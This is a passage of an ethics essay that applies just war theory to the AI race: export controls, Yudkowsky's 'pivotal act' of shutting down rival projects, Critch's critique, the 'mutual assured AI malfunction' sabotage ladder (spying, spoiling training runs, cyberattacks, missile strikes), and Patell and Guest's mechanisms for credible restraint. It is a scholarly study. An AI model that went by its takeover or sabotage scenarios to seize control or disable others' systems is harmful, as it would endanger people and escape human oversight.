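A state that wants only protection should restrict dangerous uses and, as far as it can, leave others alone. The American controls depend mostly on how powerful a chip is and where its user is headquartered. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) describes their purpose as limiting the computing power Chinese companies can use for advanced AI, both military and civilian. A respectable reason for covering both is that the same chip can help diagnose cancer or aim a missile, and the seller can't monitor its use. The American consultants of 1946 reasoned similarly when they proposed international ownership of all dangerous atomic plants, whatever their purpose.

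Export controls can still place some limits on how chips are used. The January rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), excludes military users and requires Chinese buyers to screen remote users. The remote-access requirement has an exception for commercial recommender systems, which suggest content such as videos and products.

But the January rule also gives American customers priority, and it limits shipments of each chip to China to half the number shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped 800,000 H200s to American customers, it could send China no more than 400,000, even if all of them went to hospitals. The total matters for safety, because large numbers of chips make more powerful models possible, but a limit meant only for safety would depend on how many chips a dangerous system needs rather than how many Americans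 buy. The bureau says it does not want China's computing capabilities to exceed those of the United States, which is a limit on relative power.

The United States has not limited its own AI development in the same way. In his speech about the lead, Sullivan celebrated $52 billion of new public money for the American chip industry. Whether this counts against the government depends on what it fears. If it fears the Chinese army, it can consistently restrict China's AI without limiting its own, just as a country can refuse to sell missiles to an enemy without scrapping its own. If it feared that any laboratory might lose control of its AI, controls on one country would make little sense, and shared limits like those OpenAI proposed in November 2026 would fit better. So the one-sidedness of the controls isn't evidence of bad faith about the Chinese army. But if the government later struck a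 rival's data centres, it could not cite the controls as proof that it had always worried about AI escaping its makers' control.

It is more troubling that neither the 2022 announcement nor the explanation of the January rule gives a condition for lifting the controls. "As large of a lead as possible" can't serve as one, because any lead could be larger. The bureau has set such conditions for individual companies. In 2022 it also updated a list of foreign companies whose legitimacy it had been unable to check, removing nine that had met its requirements and adding 31.

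American officials could reply that they can't verify what the Chinese army does with computers, so any promise would be worthless. That is a reason to demand inspections. China might well refuse them, but a refusal would strengthen the American case. Washington has relaxed its restrictions during talks about rare earths, but nobody has told China what safety measure or military restraint would have the same effect. One would expect the opposite if the danger from Chinese AI were the main reason for the controls.

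### What carries over from war

Just war theory sets strict conditions because war kills people, and a refusal to sell does not. On Hurka's view, a country that stops exporting its own oil is exercising a legal right. The same seems true of a country that keeps its own chips, even for a selfish reason. But the United States also prevents other countries' companies from selling theirs, and bills in the Senate would compel the Netherlands and Japan to match its restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. A country needs a better justification for stopping a trade between two other parties than for withholding its own goods.

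The ban on pretexts is the easiest to apply to export controls. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have agreed not to restrict trade in certain ways, except to protect essential security interests. In 2019, a WTO panel held in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that a state must use this exception in good faith and may not relabel ordinary trade interests as security. This resembles Blum and Goldberg's idea that someone who abuses a privilege loses it. China brought a WTO complaint about the chip controls in December 2022, but the United States denies that the WTO may judge its security decisions. Under the panel's standard, mixed motives would be acceptable if the security interest was real and the measure plausibly served it. The original controls would probably pass. The 25% charge is harder to defend on security grounds because it does not make anyone safer.

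The duty to stop once the justification is gone also applies to export controls, so it matters that the United States has named no conditions for lifting them.

The ban on seeking gain in war mostly does not apply to export controls. We would call it extortion if a state bombed one data centre and offered to spare the next in return for rare earths, but a state that offers chips for rare earths is only trading. So American bargaining over chips is not wrong in itself, though it makes the claim to be acting for protection less believable.

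This leniency makes sense only while the target has alternatives. China can build its own chips and refused many of the American ones Washington offered. If the controls gave one country an AI monopoly, its threat to cut others off from its systems could be as frightening as a threat of force. The controls therefore need a justification closer to the one required for war as they become more effective.

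## A single project that shuts down all the others

Export controls slow a rival's AI companies but leave them in business. For more than a decade, people who worry about AI have discussed a far more drastic possibility, in which the first company, government or alliance to build superintelligence uses it to stop every other AI project in the world. Its leaders would say they had prevented a catastrophe, and they would also have the only superintelligence.

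### From Bostrom's singleton to a lead for democracies

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that whether one project could shut down all the others depends largely on how quickly AI improves. If an AI system went from human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, the first project to make that transition could gain a decisive strategic advantage before a second had begun it. If the transition took decades, several projects would probably advance together.

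In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI since the early 2000s, argued that somebody has to use an early AGI for a "pivotal act" that stops everyone else. Chips that can train AI are everywhere, he wrote, and the methods keep improving, so two years after the leading project is able to destroy the world, five others will be too. If the leader merely holds back, one of the others will destroy the world anyway. His usual example of a pivotal act was to burn all GPUs, the chips that train most AI systems, using microscopic machines that hunt them down. He said he did not advocate this and chose it to show roughly how much power the job would take. He also thought that no system weak enough to be safe could carry out a pivotal act.

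According to LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, by late 2021 researchers used "pivotal act" only for good events that greatly raise the chance of success. Outsiders would most want to know whether the outcome will be good, but this definition assumes it. If a project burned its rivals' chips and then ruled the world badly, it would not have performed a pivotal act, but nobody could have known that when the chips were burned.

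By 2024 similar ideas had entered arguments about national strategy. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes two examples. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that countries with superintelligence would have "complete dominance" over those without it, and wanted the United States to get there first. Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority", and hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the West's position when the Soviet Union collapsed. Both imagined offering rivals a share of the benefits if they gave up the race, and neither proposed burning anyone's chips. But if either plan had worked, one side would have decided who else could have the most capable AI.

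Some of these views have changed. In a 2025 book with Nate Soares, Yudkowsky called for an international treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, with force as a last resort against violators. Amodei now wants the whole industry to slow down, including his own company, though he may still want democracies to stay ahead. Bostrom has explored a model in which investors from all over the world own shares in the companies that build AGI. Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay remains the main statement of his position. Yudkowsky's change matters most here because the pivotal act leaves one project with a superintelligence, while his treaty would also bind the countries that enforce it.

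### Critch on the harm done by planning it

Kamm and her critics ask whether a bad intention can make an act wrong. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that even a good intention to shut down all other projects does harm long before anyone acts on it.

He imagines a laboratory that plans to use its AGI to hack its competitors, destroy their hardware, ruin them with automated media campaigns, or threaten to do so. It has to hire people who will tolerate hostility towards everyone else, so other institutions stop wanting to work with it. Inside the laboratory, colleagues distrust anyone who expresses a more conventional opinion. If the laboratory builds something powerful, its staff feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves. Some of the staff leave and talk, and the competitors learn of the plan. Fearing for their property and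 even their physical safety, they take more risks to win.

The competitors would react this way whether the laboratory was a protector or a dominator, since they couldn't tell which. The laboratory could keep its plan secret, but if the plan leaked, the laboratory would look even more like a dominator.

Critch agrees that AGI could kill everyone and that an unsafe project will probably appear if the world lets it, but he denies that the first successful developer must therefore be the one to stop such projects. He thinks a company will probably have surprising capabilities well before it has AGI, and that it can show them to neutral, influential outsiders, who may then help to regulate the technology. He also thinks humanity should develop a way to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, but he objects to AGI developers being the ones who plan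 it.

This division of labour would also make right intention easier to judge. An agency that can disable data centres but builds no AI would not gain a monopoly by disabling them, so it would lack the most obvious selfish motive. It could still favour one laboratory over another.

In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch suggested that many people and institutions could change humanity's direction through many separate acts. One of his examples was a more secure internet with a network of pulse emitters that would shut down rogue AI. In the discussion under the post, Yudkowsky asked who would control the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had talked about burning GPUs in order to be frank about how frightening such plans are.

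Yudkowsky seems right that Critch's network would need as much coercion as a pivotal act. But it still matters how many parties control the network. If five governments had to agree before anyone could fire the emitters, none of them could use it to secure a monopoly for itself.

Another commenter distinguished two meanings of "safer". A careful project that renounces pivotal acts is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but the overall chance of disaster may be higher because a careless project may catch up. He also didn't want people to treat the subject as shameful, in case humanity turned out to need such an act. A third participant thought there was perhaps a 2% to 5% chance that an act planned in this way would be the solution.

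These replies show that we can't rule out needing a pivotal act, but not that competitors would stay calm if they heard about one. Critch's hope that outsiders would help has held up a little better than some readers expected. One, commenting again on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* about a year later, admitted that governments had moved slightly closer to stopping AI work, though no ban was in sight.

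### Attacks from ahead and attacks from behind

States might attack each other's AI projects before anyone has superintelligence. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three scenarios in which AGI could tempt a state into preventive war. They concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. The newsletter Import AI quotes the later version's finding that preventive war is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the first mover's lead to last.

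A state that is behind in AI can say that it is attacking to escape domination, but one that is ahead needs another justification, such as the danger that its rival will lose control of a system. That danger may be real, but the leaders' motives are still hard to trust. Those who expect the first mover's lead to last are the most likely to attack, and they also have the most to gain from a monopoly.

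In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to keep the peace through the threat of attack by states that are behind in the AI race. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build a superintelligence, because it would be in mortal danger whether the rival controlled the system or lost control of it. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

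The sabotage would escalate in steps:

- Spies learn what the rival is building.
- Insiders or hackers secretly spoil the training, so that the finished system disappoints.
- Open cyberattacks disable the cooling or the power supply.
- Missiles hit the data centres, though Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that anyone would need to go this far.
- In the worst case, the conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

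AI projects are hard to defend. Burying a data centre could make construction take three to five times as long and push a project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders could still betray it. A state that bids for dominance should therefore expect to lose its project. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tell each other how they will respond to particular acts, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary services. AI inspectors might eventually report whether a site complies without revealing its secrets.

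Under this scheme, a state can still protect people by halting a rival's project, but it has less to gain than the intervener in the data-centre case, because if it then races ahead it can expect its own training run to be sabotaged. The scheme stops working if one side learns to protect its own data centres. The preferred methods are also secret, which makes the saboteur's intention almost impossible to judge. On Grynaviski's account, the people an intervener protects must be able to endorse its motives, and they can't do that if they think the training run failed on its own. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience, and rejects a world in which great powers threaten preventive war to control AI.

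Katzke and Futerman argue that racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence will give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. But if both assumptions hold, an American project would give China or Russia a strong reason to attack it. The AI's abilities would also have to grow very quickly, which makes losing control of it more likely. And if the project survived both dangers, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans, so a race meant to protect democracy could end it.

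They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table reverses these last two figures, which would make restraint better whatever the rival did.) If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is better whenever p is above one ninth.

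That threshold is encouragingly low, but it depends on the assumption that winning alone is worth only 2. For a government that valued it at 9, p would have to be above one half. If a government valued it above 10, no amount of trust would help. A dominator is more or less a government that values winning alone highly, so the argument is most persuasive to governments that want safety.

### What the law said about growing powers

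Long before AI, jurists discussed whether a state may attack a neighbour that is becoming too strong. In his chapter on unjust causes of war, Grotius denied that fear of a neighbour's power justifies an attack. He argued that self-defence must be necessary, which requires moral certainty that the neighbour has both the power and the intention to harm us. If the neighbour builds a fortress on his own land, Grotius thought we should build one on ours instead of attacking.

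Neither point carries over easily to AI. A careless laboratory could kill its neighbours without intending any harm, so hostile intention can't be the only justification for stopping it. And the equivalent of building our own fortress would be joining the race, which makes the danger worse. But Grotius's demand for near certainty still makes sense. The intervener in the data-centre case had good evidence about a particular system, but a government that strikes because its rival might build something dangerous in ten years is acting on the kind of fear Grotius ruled out.

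Emer de Vattel, a Swiss jurist, allowed fearful neighbours to do more in *The Law of Nations* (1758). He agreed that growing power does not by itself justify war. But if a state had also shown injustice, greed or a desire to rule others, he thought its neighbours could justly demand guarantees, and use force if it hesitated to give them. The more probable the danger and the greater the threatened harm, the stronger the precautions they could take.

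Under Vattel's rule, an intervener has to ask for guarantees before it strikes. The rule also applies to the intervener afterwards, when it is the most powerful state in the field and has just shown that it is willing to attack. Vattel gave the right to demand guarantees to the neighbours whose safety is at stake, and an AI monopoly puts every country in that position, including those that never tried to build advanced AI. If the defeated government's own recklessness caused the strike, that weakens its claim to guarantees but not its citizens' claim. An intervener that demanded inspections from its rival can hardly object in principle when others demand them from it.

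In practice, other countries have to ask for guarantees before the strike, because Vattel's remedy for a refusal is war. They could make their support depend on those guarantees while the intervener still wants their intelligence, airspace or votes at the United Nations, though they would also need some reason to believe the intervener would keep its word.

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked Iran again in 2026. Both states have nuclear weapons, although Israel has never officially admitted having them. They said that Iran must not get a bomb, while Iran denied that it wanted one. The attacks also protected Israel's position as the only nuclear-armed state in the Middle East, which fits the RAND study's prediction that states attack to preserve monopolies. In 1974, Iran and Egypt proposed a less one-sided alternative, a zone free of nuclear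 weapons in the region. Israel has long answered that peace must come first. This answer doesn't prove bad faith, because a small state whose enemies call for its destruction can sincerely want to keep a deterrent. But a state that keeps the weapon it forbids to others can't claim to object to the weapon itself, so it has to argue that the weapon is safer in its own hands. An AI intervener would have to argue the same about its own systems.

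### A halt that also binds the intervener

We can test that claim by asking whether the intervener would accept a halt that also bound itself. A strike on the rival would give the intervener both safety and a monopoly, while a mutual halt would give it only safety. If both would remove the danger equally well, only an intervener seeking dominance rather than protection has a strong reason to prefer the strike. This test of the less monopolising alternative is like offering Weden a way to end the genocide without gaining any oil.

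The test also helps with an intervener that sincerely believes AI is safe only under its own control and therefore intends the monopoly. A mutual halt would keep advanced AI from everyone else too. An intervener that refuses one must want something more, such as the technology's benefits or the power that comes with it. Refusing also weakens its claim that the strike was a last resort.

An example from Katzke and Futerman shows how a government could honestly refuse to stop its own project before a strike, and why that is harder afterwards. An American government thinks that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10% chance that it will lose control and humanity will die. If it doesn't, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as extinction. It therefore builds the system, as a government that cared only about survival could. If it then wrecks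 China's data centres and reduces the 20% to 1%, it should, by its own figures, stop its own project too. If it carries on, it is accepting a 10% chance of extinction for the sake of something other than survival.

The same government should also judge its own project by the standard it applied to its rival's. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton was willing to accept a chance of about three in a million that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The government might choose a looser limit. But if it destroyed another country's project for exceeding that limit, it should let outsiders check that its own project stays within it.

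We learn less about an intervener's intentions from its acceptance of a mutual halt if a purely selfish state would accept one too. Roussel, Lauwaert and five colleagues (2026) model this choice in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Two of the seven work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe, but the mathematics is easy to check.

In their model, two states each choose to race or to halt for the sake of safety. A state that wins safely gets 1, and one that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, which costs both states C. A state that expects its rival to halt should halt too if

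C ≥ (W / (1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1.

Here s is the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85), P is the state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and B measures how much speed racing adds. B is (1 − s) divided by σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A state that expects its rival to race should still halt if

C ≥ (sW / (1 − s)) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

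The table shows the results of these formulas for a contest in which the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1). A C of 5 means a catastrophe would be five times as bad as a safe victory would be good.

| Position | Chance of winning if both choose alike | Halts if the rival halts | Halts even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 50% | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
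| Ahead | 88% | Always | C above 1.4 |
| Behind | 12% | C above 3.6 | C above 16.4 |

Two evenly matched states both race if C is 1 and both halt if it is 10. If C is 5, each halts only if it trusts the other to halt, which is Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. If one state is ahead and C is 2, the leader halts and the other races to overtake it. Sharing the benefits lowers the C needed for a halt. If W is 0.7, evenly matched states face the trust dilemma once C passes about 0.8, and both halt once it passes about 5.9.

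Roussel and colleagues have a good answer to people who say that a moratorium can never serve a state's interests. But their model also weakens the test, because a dominator with a comfortable lead would happily agree to a mutual halt. In the model, the leader always accepts one, even if it considers a catastrophe no worse than an ordinary defeat, because it will still be ahead when the halt ends.

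The test therefore has to offer a halt that doesn't preserve the intervener's lead. It might require the intervener to shut down its strongest systems or put them under joint control, and let everyone resume at the same time once inspectors it did not appoint are satisfied. An intervener seeking dominance would lose what it fought for under these terms, whereas one seeking to protect people would lose some convenience and perhaps some useful medicine.

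Governments act on their beliefs about C and W. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter signed by more than 30,000 people, the declaration by 28 countries at Bletchley Park later that year, and the safety institutes that governments founded afterwards. The perceived value of winning may have risen as well. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!". They also think China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, the United States would give up less by halting than many in Washington assume.

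### If nobody else will agree to halt

An intervener could reply that the less monopolising alternative doesn't exist. Hendrycks and colleagues call a voluntary moratorium implausible because armies want the same abilities that make AI dangerous. Without a way to verify a treaty, each side would expect the other to cheat and keep developing AI in secret. In 2022 Yudkowsky thought restraint by the powerful would only delay the disaster unless progress in chips and software stopped everywhere. Roussel and colleagues accept that a halt can serve both states' interests and still fail because nobody can verify it.

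Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about verification. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, and inspection has worked for other weapons under those conditions. Their expectation looks doubtful now that the leading laboratories sell their most capable public models to ordinary businesses. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Root (2026), gives a different reason for hope. When Root adds the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation to a model of the race, conditions for cooperation can appear.

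If a mutual halt really was impossible, failing to get one isn't evidence against the intervener's intention, and we should look instead at how hard it tried. The Baruch Plan showed that a state can offer terms it expects its rival to refuse, so an offer alone is weak evidence of effort. An intervener could provide stronger evidence by opening its own data centres to foreign inspectors before anyone else agreed to do so, because this requires nobody else's consent and means giving up some secrecy.

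The objection is also much weaker after the strike. Before it, each side could fear that the other would cheat. Afterwards, the intervener can find and destroy new projects, so the rival's promises matter less. The main doubt is then whether the intervener will restrain itself, and it can stop its own work without a treaty.

The intervener could still have two honest reasons for carrying on. First, it may need advanced AI to find hidden projects, as Yudkowsky's argument against weak pivotal acts suggests. This would justify keeping a system for that purpose, perhaps with the joint off-switch that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. It would not justify selling the system, using it for weapons, or training a stronger one without evidence that the search requires it. Second, a halt delays cures, and people will die waiting for them. But most of those people live in other countries, and an intervener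 acting for their benefit should ask their governments, which may prefer to wait, or to take the risk only if they share control of the system.

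## An American promise not to exploit a lead in AI

An intervener that has halted its rival could try to reassure others by promising not to use its lead against them. Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could make such a promise believable. They suppose that only the United States has AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks, and that this might give it a decisive strategic advantage. Other governments would then worry about "trampling", in which the United States uses that advantage to end their existence as independent states. A government that feared this enough might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war.

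Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean a decision not to threaten other countries' survival, even with AI that would make it easy. They defend it on grounds of self-interest, because a preventive war with a country of similar strength would badly damage the United States even if it was likely to win. The promise is narrow, since the United States would give up such threats but could keep its AI, its lead and its profits.

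In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney explains why ordinary promises fail here, using the political scientist James Fearon's account of why rational states fight. States mostly keep agreements because they would lose trade and allies by breaking them. Other countries can't punish a state that has a decisive strategic advantage in this way, so they can't rely on any treaty it signed earlier. Delaney thinks these countries would happily let a rival build superintelligence if they could be sure of sharing the wealth and keeping their independence.

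### Power shifts and type shifts

Patell and Guest describe two obstacles to a believable promise. The first is the power shift. A penalty that would hurt the United States today may be trivial once it has powerful AI. Suppose it deposits $500 billion abroad and agrees to forfeit the money if it breaks its promise. That is about 1.7% of a year's output in a $30 trillion economy, but less than 0.2% if AI makes the economy ten times larger.

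The second is the type shift. In signalling theory, a state's "type" is what it privately wants, which is fixed in most models. But elections replace governments, so keeping a sincere promise may depend on people who never made it. A president may also start to want dominance once it is within reach. No official has ever held this much power, so even a long record of moderation is weak evidence of how anyone would use it.

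If people can predict how rich the United States will become, a larger penalty for breaking the promise can offset the shift in power. Choosing a penalty is harder for leaders whose aims nobody knows yet.

### Four kinds of costly signal

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021) sorts costly signals by when a state pays and whether the payment depends on what it does later:

- Tying hands: the state pays later, and only if it breaks its word. A public vow works this way if voters or allies would punish a breach.
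- Sunk costs: the state pays now, whatever it does later, as when it spends money on mobilising troops.
- Installment costs: the state pays later, whatever it does, as when it has to maintain a base in an ally's country.
- Reducible costs: the state pays now but can recover some of the cost by acting as it said it would. Bomb shelters are expensive, but they reduce a country's losses if it does go to war.

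These examples are about resolve, the willingness to fight. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* reports experiments in which all four signals made a state more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs did so even when they were low. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, found that both tying hands and sinking costs affected how members of Israel's parliament judged a state's resolve. But governments may rarely sink costs for this purpose. *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (2024) reviewed the standard examples and found almost no clear cases.

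Restraint is harder to signal than resolve. A state that cares a lot about a dispute will give up more to be taken seriously than one that hardly cares, so what it gives up can show how much it cares. But an aggressive state on its way to a decisive advantage has more reason to look harmless than a restrained one, because it would not only avoid a preventive war but also get to dominate everyone afterwards.

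The difficulty with tying hands is finding someone to impose the penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Foreign governments would want to punish the breach, but might no longer be able to. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because the United States might prefer to be an admired rich country than a hated ruler of the world, but they doubt this would be enough.

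### A numerical example

The appendices to *Demonstrating Restraint* model the problem as a game. The United States first chooses whether to send a costly signal. Its rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the United States gets its decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it.

Suppose peace is worth 0 to both sides, and each loses 20 in a preventive war. An aggressive United States gains 60 by exploiting its lead over its rival, and a restrained one gains nothing. The rival loses 100 if it is exploited, so it should attack when it thinks the chance of that is above 20%. At 50%, it expects to lose 50 by waiting and 20 by fighting.

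Now suppose the signal costs 70. The table shows what the United States ends up with if the rival leaves it alone.

| Type of cost | Either type holds back | Aggressive type tramples |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | 0 | −10 |
| Sunk | −70 | −10 |
| Installment | −70 | −10 |
| Reducible | 0 | −10 |

With tied hands or a refundable deposit, even an aggressive United States does better by holding back, so the rival is safe. Any penalty above 60 has this effect. With sunk or installment costs, the United States loses the 70 whether or not it holds back, so an aggressive one does better by exploiting its lead, which recovers 60.

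The United States can't show a rival that it is restrained by paying a cost that does not depend on its later conduct. A restrained United States would pay at most 20 to avoid a war that costs 20. An aggressive one would pay up to 80, because it avoids the same war and also gains 60. Any price high enough to deter the aggressive type therefore also deters the restrained type, and between 20 and 80 only the aggressive type would pay.

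The penalty of 70 doesn't separate the two types either. Both accept it because keeping the promise gives them 0, while refusing the penalty leads to war. The rival becomes safe without learning which type it faces.

Patell and Guest find one exception. An aggressive government may fear that if it leaves its advantage unused, its rival will catch up and threaten it. Suppose it counts this as a loss of 30, and the penalty for breaking the promise is 100. If it makes the promise, it loses 30 by keeping it or 40 by breaking it. If it refuses and fights at once, it loses only 20, so it prefers war to making the promise. Because only a restrained government then makes the promise, doing so reveals its intentions.

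In the same example, if new wealth makes the penalty of 70 feel like 7, an aggressive United States gains 53 by breaking its promise. For the type shift, Patell and Guest calculate that even a rival convinced of current American restraint should attack if the chance of a change to aggression exceeds the cost of war divided by the loss from trampling, which is 20% here. They apply this to promises that tie the state's hands, which seems too pessimistic when the penalty is large. A penalty of 70 restrains any government that values trampling at 60, even one that has only recently become aggressive. The danger is a later government that values trampling at, say, 90 and so gains 20 by breaking the promise. If each election brings a 5% chance of such a government, the total risk passes 20% at the fifth election.

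### What the United States could do soon

Patell and Guest suggest several measures that need no new technology. Diplomats could repeat the promise regularly. Promises are easy to make, but frequent contact might help other countries notice if American aims were changing. The government could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave.

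Congress could also take back some control over the use of force. This would make it harder for a president to attack a rival without anyone at home objecting, but the wording would matter, as it did in the promise to Cuba. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week. An attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and finish in an afternoon. A president could also act covertly, and existing law lets the White House limit which members of Congress it informs.

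Some of these measures could alarm the people they are meant to reassure. If the Pentagon announced stricter oversight of secret weapons designed by AI, America's rivals might conclude that such weapons were coming. Patell and Guest think the benefits probably outweigh this risk, because the announcement would be only weak evidence of a decisive advantage.

### Taking the option away

The United States could also try to make trampling impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It could build AI that lacks the abilities trampling would require, such as designing new superweapons or crippling another country's computer networks. Or it could build AI that has those abilities but refuses to use them for trampling, even if the president orders it to. A rival that was sure of either guarantee would not need to know anything about American intentions.

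The rival would find it hard to be sure that the United States was keeping its promise. Developers can't yet make AI systems reliably refuse requests, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. The rival would need to check every advanced system it knew about and establish that there were no others, which might mean tracking most of the computing power in the United States. Even an AI doing ordinary research in materials or biology might make a dangerous discovery that the army could use without further help from AI.

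AI systems also help to build their successors. A guarantee about one system is worth little if that system can help train another without the guarantee, so each system would have to refuse to build a successor that lacked it. Patell and Guest point out that this would itself be dangerous. People need to be able to correct an AI system's goals if they turn out to be wrong, and a technique for permanently locking a principle into AI would work just as well for a bad principle.

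### Deposits, shields and automatic penalties

Three more speculative mechanisms would either put something valuable at risk or limit what American weapons can do. Patell and Guest admit that the United States is very unlikely to accept any of them today.

The first is escrow, in which a third party holds American assets and keeps them if the United States breaks its promise. This is a reducible cost, meaning that the United States recovers it by keeping the promise. The main weakness is that AI would make the United States more powerful, so any deposit Congress would approve might soon be too small to matter. It is also unclear when to return the deposit, because an aggressive government could wait to get it back and then attack.

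Holding AI chips abroad partly solves the problem of timing. The United States could use the chips remotely indefinitely, so the host country would never need to return them. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. US forces might try to recover the chips first, but they would have to surprise the host and the victim at the same time. The arrangement's main weakness is that the United States could build enough computing power at home to do without the chips abroad. The host would need to know what share of the total it held, and the United States would have to keep sending new chips as the old ones became obsolete.

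The second mechanism is the active shield, which Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, proposed in the 1980s. An active shield is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Such weapons would have to make up most of the American arsenal, because rivals would otherwise fear the rest. The greatest weakness of an active shield is that someone could deceive it. The Americans might fake an attack on themselves to unlock their weapons, or an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked. A simpler rule, such as one that disables a missile when it enters a certain country's airspace, would be harder to cheat because the missile would only have to detect its own location.

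The third is automatic degradation, which would damage or lock important American assets if sensors detected an American first strike. It might cut the power to military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a loosely similar rule, under which UN sanctions returned automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to prevent it. The main weakness is that a false alarm could trigger the mechanism, so an enemy able to fake evidence of a first strike could disarm the United States without attacking. A human override would reduce that danger, but an aggressive government could take control of the override.

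### Why uncertainty helps

Patell and Guest conclude that if rivals were sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to trample them, reassuring them would be very hard, though perhaps possible with a great deal of political effort and some technical breakthroughs. They are more hopeful about a realistic case, in which rivals doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the Americans will get it, or that the Americans would use it to trample them.

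In the numerical example, the rival attacks if it puts the overall chance of being trampled above 20%. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, an 80% chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and a 50% chance that the United States would then trample its rival. Multiplying these gives 32%, so the rival attacks. To prevent this, American promises only have to reduce the 50% figure to about 31%. If the first two figures were 100%, promises would have to reduce it to 20%. If the first two were 60% and the third stayed at 50%, the overall chance would be 18%, and the rival would hold back without any promise.

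Delaney gives a better than even chance that the only country with superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage. A reader who replied put the chance below 10%, mainly because it is so hard to stop a nuclear power from retaliating. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that the outcome depends on the size of the gap, so China is unlikely to lose its independence if its AI stays nearly as good as America's. A rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance for only a few years.

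Official statements could shift the estimates in the opposite direction. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* quotes the claim in the Trump administration's National Security Strategy that AI "will decide the future of military power". A rival that believes this will raise its first figure and may raise its third.

Once an intervener has wrecked its rival's data centres, it has lost most of the benefit of uncertainty, because everyone knows it is ahead and willing to attack. The rival may still hold back, but perhaps only because it can no longer win, so the absence of war doesn't show that anyone believes the intervener's promises.

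### Who enforces the halt

The intervener might go further and try to give up its monopoly, but if it simply shuts down its AI and stops watching everyone else, the race may start again. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

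A lasting halt therefore needs someone strong enough to enforce it, and after the strike that is the intervener. If it leaves, it risks the catastrophe it acted to prevent. If it stays in charge, everyone is safe from reckless projects but has no protection from the intervener. An intervener that wants to protect others thus has a real reason to stay, and one that wants to dominate them can use the same reason as a convincing excuse.

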